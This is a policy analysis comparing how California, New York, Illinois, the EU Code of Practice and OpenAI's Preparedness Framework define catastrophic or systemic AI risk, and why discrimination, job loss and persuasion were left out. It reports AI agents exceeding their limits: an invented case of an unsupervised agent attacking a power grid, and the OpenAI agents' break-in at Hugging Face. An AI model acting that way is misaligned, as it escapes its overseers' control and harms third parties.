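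The definition also affects which whistleblowers SB 53 protects. The act covers employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who discovers that a model gives older job applicants lower scores has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk leaves local governments more room to regulate the harms it excludes. The act overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a broader definition would have overridden more of them. SB 53 does not stop a city from regulating biased hiring software, for example. The act also states that its duties are in addition to those in other laws.

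### Four invented cases

Suppose that a developer can foresee each of these outcomes, and that its frontier model would materially contribute to all of them:

- An AI agent that nobody is supervising breaks into an electricity company's control system and burns out transformers worth $3 billion.
- Sixty people die over a year after separate conversations in which a chatbot persuaded them to stop taking essential medicine.
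- Employers replace staff with the model, and the staff lose $8 billion in wages over three years.
- A biased model screens job applications for several large employers and wrongly turns away a million people.

| Case | Large enough? | Right kind of loss? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot deaths | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
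| Lost wages | Yes, in dollars | Probably not | No | No |
| Biased screening | No deaths or dollars to count | No | Possibly | No |

Only the cyberattack qualifies, because the agent was working alone. If a human hacker had directed the agent throughout, the same fire damage to the transformers would not count unless the agent had also escaped somebody's control.

The single-incident rule is the main obstacle to bringing the chatbot deaths under the act's definition. A lawyer for the families could argue that the release of one faulty update on a particular day was a single incident. That argument has some chance, because the act does not define "incident" and tells courts to read the act liberally. But the lawyer would also have to show that the chatbot's conduct is on the act's list. Giving a customer bad medical advice does not involve weapons or evading anyone's control. That leaves murder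 or assault, and it would be hard to show that a human who had said the same things was guilty of either.

The July 2025 version of the bill counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and sixty similar conversations look much more like a course of conduct than an incident. But its threshold was more than 100 people, so sixty deaths would have been too few. The final bill halved the threshold and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", which makes it easier for a single explosion to qualify but harder for a pattern of separate harms to do so.

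The lost wages are eight times the financial threshold, but they still don't meet three elements of the definition. Pay that people have not yet earned is hard to describe as their property. Thousands of separate decisions by employers over three years are not one incident. Even if the legislature fixed both problems, the list of conduct would exclude the case, because doing office work under a manager's supervision is neither a crime nor an escape from control. This example does not show how large such losses are in reality.

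The biased model falls outside the definition because of the kind of loss it causes. It may meet the single-incident rule, since one overnight run of the software could reject all one million applicants. But no one has died or lost property, and changing the numerical thresholds would not bring the model within the definition, because the definition does not count what the applicants lost. California legislators have taken up automated decisions at work in a separate bill.

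Deleting the single-incident rule, which critics often target, would probably not bring any of the three excluded cases under the definition, because each also falls outside its list of conduct.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" for the same kinds of dangers. AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight.

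SB 1047 was somewhat broader than SB 53. Its financial threshold was $500 million. Damage from a "series of cyberattacks" could be counted together, and an attack could count even if a model had only given precise instructions for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes an earlier version that expressly included damage from cyberattacks "over multiple related incidents". The bill also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A court might have stretched this clause to cover the sixty chatbot deaths. Lost wages and rejected job applications would have stayed outside this bill too, because they are not matters of public safety in any ordinary sense.

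The bigger difference was in what developers had to do. Before training a large model, they had to be able to shut it down completely. They had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat violations.

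The Senate had passed a version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Most of the opposition came from outside the legislature. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) describes staunch opposition from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for refusing to sign the bill. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where it was used. He did not object to the bill's list of harms, and he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

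Part of Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 points toward a broader scope. He wrote that the bill failed to consider whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data", a description that fits hiring software much better than a bioweapon. He also noted that in the 30 days before the veto he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks, and he praised the legislature for proposals on misinformation, privacy and workforce disruption.

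### The working group and the amendments

In September 2024 Newsom asked three academic leaders to advise the state: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in June 2025 and supplied many of the ideas in SB 53.

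Bommasani and colleagues left labor and the environment out of their report because of how they understood Newsom's request. They described both as subjects for further work with other experts, and never argued that job loss mattered less than a cyberattack.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy drew on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report to sort risks into two groups. Those with clear evidence of harm included bias, scams and privacy violations. Those with unclear but growing evidence included large-scale effects on the labor market, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. On this account, the strength of the evidence gave no reason for SB 53 to cover biological attacks and leave out job loss, and the evidence for bias was stronger than for either. The report added that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft,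 citing OpenAI's o3 model, which outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

They also recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee's staff used this idea in their September analysis to justify the list in SB 53. They reasoned that each listed capability would once have required an expert, and that a search engine can only direct a person to information, whereas a frontier model can assemble it into a method. This is a sensible reason to include bioweapons but a weaker reason to stop there, since software that can do much of the work in an office also goes well beyond a search engine.

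On incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to begin with "a tightly defined set of harms". Reporting systems in other fields had sometimes collected so many reports that important cases were overlooked. They also recommended that agencies regularly review the reports for unexpected kinds of harm and revise the criteria. They suggested that legislators might give agencies the authority to expand the criteria themselves.

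SB 53 became narrower as it went through the Assembly. In July it covered damage to "rights in money or property", and crimes that a model committed with "limited human intervention". By September, legislators had shortened the first phrase to "property" and limited the crimes to those with no meaningful human involvement. They had also added the exceptions for equity, public information and the federal government. The only change that broadened the bill was lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

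In the same weeks, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of a developer's internal use of its models confidential. The committee's staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The committee had approved the broader version by 10 votes to 0 before any of these changes.

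Anthropic supported the final bill. In a letter that the committee printed, the company welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. AI safety groups and several unions, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, also supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless it was amended further.

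### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. It used the term "critical harm", which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons or from a model's autonomous conduct. Penalties for breaking its transparency rules could reach $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offenses.

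New York Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's or else veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to a compromise that kept some of the original provisions. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

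New York's amended RAISE Act uses the term "catastrophic risk". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the definition, which has California's 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and its single-incident rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, considers the two definitions the same. New York also has its own section on loss of equity. The amendments therefore lowered the casualty threshold but added no new kind of harm.

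Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, repeats California's main clause almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. All four invented cases should have the same outcome in all three states.

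Illinois changed the duties on developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither of the other states requires. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on January 1, 2027. Together with California, these states have about 20 percent of the US population but roughly 40 percent of the country's AI market, according to lawmakers' estimate reported by Capitol News Illinois (2026). If the estimate is roughly right, California's definition will in practice apply to most frontier models sold in the United States.

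### Did the narrow scope win the votes?

The state bills are a reasonable place to test the consensus argument.

| Bill | Harm threshold | Notable duties and penalties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Reasonable care, shutdown, annual audits, no unreasonably risky releases | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Published framework and reports; up to $1 million per violation | Signed |
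| RAISE, original (2025) | 100 people or $1 billion | Safety framework, incident reports; up to $30 million for repeat offenses | Signed after a deal to rewrite it |
| RAISE, amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Published framework and reports | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Framework, reports, annual audits from 2028; up to $3 million | Signed |

Every bill in the table is about catastrophes, and one of them failed outright, so a narrow scope was not enough for a bill to become law. The outcomes in California more closely follow how demanding the duties were. Newsom objected to stringent standards, and Anthropic welcomed their removal. The business groups that still wanted changes in September 2025 complained about trade secrets, whistleblower rules, the size of the fines and the exemption for smaller developers. In the parts of their letter that the committee printed,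 they did not ask for a shorter list of harms.

This evidence is not conclusive, because scope and duties changed together. SB 1047 had a catch-all clause with no clear limit, which a company facing heavy penalties would have good reason to dislike. Somebody also cared enough about SB 53's definition to obtain the exclusion for equity. By 2025, models had also become more capable, and Newsom had a report from experts he had chosen.

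Illinois complicates the explanation based on light duties. Its legislators added an audit requirement similar to one that California legislators had removed a year earlier, and the bill still became law. Perhaps legislators can attach heavier duties to a definition once companies have accepted it elsewhere. That would support the consensus argument, but the evidence comes from only one state, and the audits there have not started.

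The scope of SB 53 also affects how burdensome its duties are. Publishing a framework adds little work for Anthropic because the company already tests its models for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the definition included lost wages, the same duty to assess and publish would require methods that hardly exist. The narrow scope may have helped the bill pass, more because it limited this burden than because it reflected agreement about values.

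The supporters of SB 53 are better evidence of real agreement. Unions and a company whose products may cause job loss both backed the bill, which does not address that harm. This is close to what Sunstein had in mind, since people with different priorities endorsed the same text. It is hard to know how much the list of harms contributed to their support, because the bill also protected whistleblowers and gave labor organizations three of the fourteen seats on a panel to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

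Once one large state has acted, the next has a reason to copy its definition whatever its legislators think of the harms listed, so the fact that three states share a definition does not show that each agreed with it independently. Hochul reportedly wanted California's text because it was California's. Bommasani and colleagues had advised states to align their rules so that developers would not face different requirements in each state.

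No bill in the table combined light duties with a broad list of harms, so nobody can say whether covering discrimination or job loss would have kept SB 53 from becoming law. The dozen bills Newsom signed in September 2024 suggest that legislation on other harms can win majorities, at least when each harm has its own bill. This partly supports the other-laws argument and counts against the idea that catastrophe is the only AI danger on which legislators can agree.

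### A strength or a gap

The Reason Foundation praises SB 53 partly on the grounds that a narrow law stays close to demonstrated risks. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill is hard to reconcile with that view. Committee staff listed bias and workforce displacement among the risks that had already had real-world effects, and described loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors as "less-established". They also called the potential implications for labor displacement, inequality, democracy and human rights "profound", though the bill addresses none of these directly.

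Since then, the evidence for the listed dangers has become stronger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so loss of control is no longer seen only in laboratory experiments. Defenders of SB 53 can now cite actual events to justify the dangers it lists. But these events don't make job loss or discrimination any less real, so they don't justify leaving those harms out.

Lofgren and Marcus complained that SB 1047 was too narrow, and their complaint applies more strongly to SB 53. Marcus still supported SB 1047, which was consistent because a person can support a law on bioweapons while regarding it as incomplete. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, so passing it did not prevent the state from also regulating hiring software.

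The case for starting narrow is weaker if nobody is responsible for checking whether to widen the law later. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. This yearly review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk" or whether its list of harms is still the right one, although Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that kind of review for incident reports. The legislature can still amend the definition at any time. Incident reports are unlikely to reveal gaps in the list, because developers only have to report incidents that fit the existing categories. Members of the public can send in reports too, but they must explain why an incident qualifies, and the state does not have to read them.

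## The place of fundamental rights in the EU Code of Practice

California's legislators wrote their list of dangers into the statute. The European Union instead defined systemic risk broadly in its AI Act of 2024, naming fundamental rights in the definition, and a later Code of Practice lists the risks developers have to assess. Independent experts drafted the Code, and partway through they removed discrimination from the risks that every developer must treat as systemic. The legislators who had negotiated the Act protested that they had never intended this.

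### The definition in Article 3(65)

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include the number of users.

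The developer must then test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. How much work this involves depends on Article 3(65), which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces. Under that article, a systemic risk is one that:

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole"; and
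- can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model to the many products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights include privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. Unlike SB 53, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so small harms to millions of people could qualify.

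The dispute is about the first condition. Weak models can also discriminate, and software was unfairly rejecting loan applicants long before frontier models existed. If "specific to" means that a risk must come from abilities only the most advanced models have, the definition excludes most discrimination and most damage to privacy. It still includes those harms if the phrase only indicates which models the law covers.

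The strict reading fits the wording better, since the definition ties the risk itself to the capabilities. But recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, trace almost all of this recital to the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international agreement on advanced AI. Caroli helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer. A recital can guide how an article is interpreted but can't override it, so the question was still open when drafting of the Code began.

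### From six risks to four

The Commission appointed chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, and hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups commented. One chair, Yoshua Bengio, also leads the International AI Safety Report. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks, and the final version lists four.

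| Version | Risks every signatory must treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offense, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Developers may identify more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offense, weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must consider a further list |
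| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offense, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Developers must add a risk if it is foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must follow a set process to look for more |

("Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.)

The second draft's entry on discrimination described a diffuse harm quite well, covering the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and financial stability. Critics called these risks optional. Developers did have to select any of them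 that met the two conditions in the table, but they also decided whether the conditions were met.

The definition of epistemic harm also narrowed, though this attracted less attention. In the first draft, the entry on manipulation included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The second draft still mentioned distortions of public discourse and knowledge. The third covered only manipulation that caused people to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. The final Code covers beliefs again as well as behavior, but requires a "strategic distortion" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. This includes a propaganda campaign but not a slow, unplanned decline in what people know.

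The chairs also changed how they described systemic risks in general. The first draft included risks that develop gradually and risks where "no clear actor can be identified", which is close to structural harm. From the second draft on, the text listed speed, irreversibility, chain reactions and the power of a few actors or events to do great damage as typical features. The final Code treats these features as contributing factors, so a slow harm can still qualify as a systemic risk without them.

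None of the four versions names job loss. The first two mention economic stability among the further risks, the third mentions the financial system, and the final Code mentions economic security and the concentration of power.

### What a developer must do

The Code is voluntary. Developers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, while those who don't sign must show another way that they meet the same legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the final text, sets out the procedure.

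| Step | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | The developer decides, after a set process |
| Analysis | Scenarios, model tests, risk modeling, estimates of probability and severity, monitoring after release | The same, once identified |
| Limits | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
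| Unacceptable risk | Add safeguards and reassess; restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary | The same, once identified |

The identification step therefore matters most for risks outside the four that the Code specifies. The developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and economic security. The developer then checks each risk against three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65).

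The developer of the biased model in the California examples, which wrongly turned away a million job applicants, would have to start with discrimination on the list. The risk easily meets two conditions, because the effect on the market is large and the bias spreads at scale. But a much weaker model could have rejected the same people, so on the strict reading the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and the developer can drop it.

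Job loss might pass the capability test more easily than bias if the test is applied consistently. An AI agent that can do most of an office worker's job relies on abilities that older models lacked, and mass unemployment would certainly affect the EU market. But no developer has to conclude that job loss qualifies, and a company that sells such agents has little reason to.

Torraco argues in *Taming systemic risk* that the EU must not delegate the protection of fundamental rights to private actors. The final Code gives some control over the process to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers. Developers must describe to it how they looked for risks of all five types. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may never learn why a company left discrimination out.

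The rules on reporting incidents are broader. A developer must report within 15 days if its model directly or indirectly led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, to property or to the environment. Discrimination can therefore trigger a report even if the developer never assessed it as a systemic risk. The reporting rule helps only after somebody has discovered the discrimination and connected it to the model.

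### Why the drafters narrowed the list

In short explanations published with the third draft, the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. In a later statement, which the Future of Life Institute reprints with the final text, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter explained their worry about a looser approach. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Among other remedies, they suggested that the Commission state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

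On March 25, 2025, the Act's negotiators replied in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories came from several political groups and included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They argued that the chairs had confused which models the law covers with which risks developers must assess. High-impact capabilities help to decide whether a model is covered, but the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk, including risks to rights and democracy. They also thought it undemocratic for a code of practice to narrow what legislators had agreed.

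The negotiators know what they intended, but their reading makes the words "specific to" almost redundant. The strict reading also has a problem, because the Commission can designate a model for its impact alone. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. According to its makers, R1 used too little computing power to pass the threshold, but the Commission could designate it because so many people used it. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without doing anything about harmful bias. It would be odd to regulate a model because it is widely used and then ignore the harms that result from that use.

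The chairs also cited proportionality, as they did not want to impose burdens that were excessive for the purpose. Some stakeholders had told them that measurable tiers might not suit every risk. They stopped asking developers to forecast when a model would reach each tier, and asked for forecasts of dangerous capabilities instead. They reasoned, fairly as far as measurement goes, that outcomes such as "widespread economic damage" are harder to predict.

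But the problem with tiers doesn't justify removing discrimination from the compulsory list. The final Code lets developers use other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, though only for risks outside the four on that list. The chairs could have kept discrimination on the list and extended this exception to it.

The joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* responded to a related argument, that the Code would be easy to follow because it resembled many companies' existing safety frameworks. Its signatories, who included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, said that all but one of the company frameworks cited in support of the draft failed to address human rights meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. A legal list of risks based on company practice will tend to repeat the companies' omissions. The signatories also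 pointed out that outside evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had identified.

### Could other EU laws fill the gap?

The chairs described the risks they had removed as serious but "better addressed" by other rules. They named the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Naming specific laws makes this version of the other-laws argument unusually easy to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organization, examined all four laws and found gaps in each. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) covers the AI Act in the most detail.

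The Act's other chapters regulate AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. Suppose a company builds a career advice app on a frontier model, and the app steers women toward worse-paid jobs. If the app isn't in one of the Act's high-risk categories, these chapters do nothing about the bias. A hiring tool counts as high-risk, but its maker only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. It probably can't retrain someone else's model. The duty to examine data for bias applies to the tool's maker, so it covers the model's developer only if they are the same company. Most private companies that use high-risk systems don't have to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. Under the third draft of the Code, the model's developer was to record how it had looked for bias, but did not have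 to pass this information on.

The other laws fit even less well:

- The GDPR protects personal data. Europe's data protection authorities have said that they must decide case by case whether the law applies to a given AI model, and CDT thought the Code should have helped to settle what developers have to do.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. A company that just supplies a model has no such duty.
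- The Digital Markets Act covers large technology companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for certain core services. It doesn't require anyone to assess risks to fundamental rights.

CDT's analysis of the laws that the chairs named is convincing, but it omits ordinary European equality law, which forbids employers to discriminate whatever software they use. A rejected applicant can still bring a claim against the employer, but nobody is responsible for checking the model before thousands of employers start to use it, a gap that a systemic risk assessment could fill.

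The EU has since postponed the chapters the chairs relied on most. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the rules for standalone high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on frontier models since August 2026. The rules on cyberattacks and weapons will therefore have been enforceable for at least 16 months before the rules meant to deal with biased hiring tools apply.

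By contrast, the same amending law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2, 2026. Both harms were on the third draft's optional list. Separate legislation can evidently deal with a harm that the Code leaves to developers' judgment, and a ban is stronger than a risk assessment. But the EU needed a new law to do this, which suggests that the laws the chairs cited in 2025 were not enough.

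### Does bias grow with capability?

CDT also disputed the factual premise of the narrower list, citing a 2024 study of dialect prejudice by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They gave language models texts written in African American English and in standard American English and compared what the models associated with the writers. Larger models understood African American English better, but increasing a model's size could also make it more prejudiced against speakers of the dialect. So it isn't safe to assume that developers will solve discrimination just by building better models.

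The study helps CDT less with the legal question. Evidence that bias increases with scale shows that the risk depends on capability, but the final Code counts this only as a contributing characteristic. The essential characteristic is that the risk must be *specific* to high-impact capabilities, and smaller models in the study were prejudiced too. Hofmann and colleagues also tested models that are now several generations old. CDT would have a better legal case with evidence of a kind of discrimination that only the most advanced models can carry out. One example might be an agent that interviews candidates and infers their health or religion from subtle clues.

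In a second study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing risk in four areas: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons, and discrimination and bias. Three measures had the support of more than 60 percent of experts in every area: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release.

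The Code requires roughly these measures for its specified risks, so if the experts are right, developers would not need an entirely separate system to deal with discrimination. The survey records opinions about what would work, though, and an audit for bias needs different tests and people from an audit for bioweapons. The survey supports using the same procedure for both risks, but it doesn't show that the procedure would cost little or that anyone can define a capability threshold for bias.

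### The Digital Services Act as a model

The Digital Services Act doesn't cover most AI developers, but it shows how a law can address diffuse harms without defining a catastrophe. Each year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks from their services, including effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and the well-being of children. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

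Under this system, the duty to assess risks depends on the size of the audience, not on an incident. This makes sense for diffuse harms because their total grows with the number of people affected. An assessment can properly cover a recommendation algorithm that makes ten million teenagers slightly unhappier, even though no single teenager could show much harm. The AI Act's negotiators had this law in mind when they argued in their letter that a company responsible for a designated model should, like a large platform, assess the whole range of risks without a further test of significance.

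An initial analysis of the first assessments, cited by CDT, found that platforms had concentrated on risks created by their users and paid less attention to risks from the design of their own services, including their algorithms. A company that has to look for diffuse harms will prefer to find them in other people's behavior. The same could happen with AI models, where a developer can blame discrimination on the employers who use its product. If companies have a broad duty to assess risks, an outsider must therefore be able to tell them when they have overlooked risks from their own products.

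### Did the narrower list win agreement?

Most of the leading developers signed the Code, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts of the rules, especially those on copyright.

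xAI offers some support for the consensus argument, since it disliked much of the Code but accepted the chapter containing the list of risks. But nobody offered the companies a final text with discrimination on the list, so we can't tell how many would have refused it. The duties also became lighter between drafts. For example, the second draft required developers to publish their frameworks and model reports as a rule, while the third required this only where necessary.

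Companies also had a strong reason to sign regardless of what the list contained. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how developers should assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the Code gives them a recognized way to do it. Meta, which didn't sign, still has to comply with the Act. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of shared values than a purely voluntary pledge would be.

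Narrowing the list also cost the chairs some agreement. Politicians from rival parties had accepted a binding definition that includes fundamental rights, and several of them then rejected the chairs' version of it. Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting objected as well. So did one AI company. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* renewed its objections to the selected risks and asked for attention to more immediate concerns. (Sixteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an event that two of the four selected risks describe rather well.)

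Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements fits this history. The legislators agreed on an abstract definition that contained both "fundamental rights" and "specific to the high-impact capabilities", without settling how the two phrases would work together. The disagreement emerged when somebody had to write a list. This partly supports the case for narrow definitions, because agreement on everyday harms became harder once those harms had to be translated into duties. But it also shows that a legislature can pass a binding law on frontier models with a broad definition of risk, which none of the American states discussed in the previous section tried to do.

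### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Future of Life Institute explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules.

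Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. With so few staff, the office will probably start with the four specified risks, where developers have clear duties and the tests are most advanced. The Hugging Face break-in gives the office another reason to start there. Gao reports that Benifei, who had protested in 2025 about the neglect of fundamental rights, complained after the break-in that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

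The Commission could still return to a broader reading, because the Code doesn't replace the definition in the Act. Any person or company can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach of the rules it enforces. Somebody could complain that a developer wrongly left discrimination out of its assessment, and the office would then have to take a position on what "specific to" means.

The Commission doesn't seem to have revised the list of risks since July 2025. Its main recent guidance on the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and check its handling of systemic risk. The chairs had recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first review would come in July 2027, five months before the postponed rules on hiring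 tools take effect.

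## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks

The EU Code dropped discrimination from its compulsory list of risks but kept harmful manipulation. Three months before the Code was finished, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tests for before releasing a model. OpenAI also published its criteria for choosing those risks, so readers can work out which parts of its definition exclude slow harms.

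### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but that a model could produce it at almost no cost.

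OpenAI graded persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders. A low-risk model was about as convincing as a poor article, and a medium-risk model matched a typical newspaper opinion piece. A high-risk model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

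Under these grades, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and had to stop developing one that remained critical despite them. By April 2025 its recent models had reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The next grade up would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered the score to medium.

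Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A second tier of "research categories" covers capabilities that need more study, such as help with nuclear weapons. Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level."

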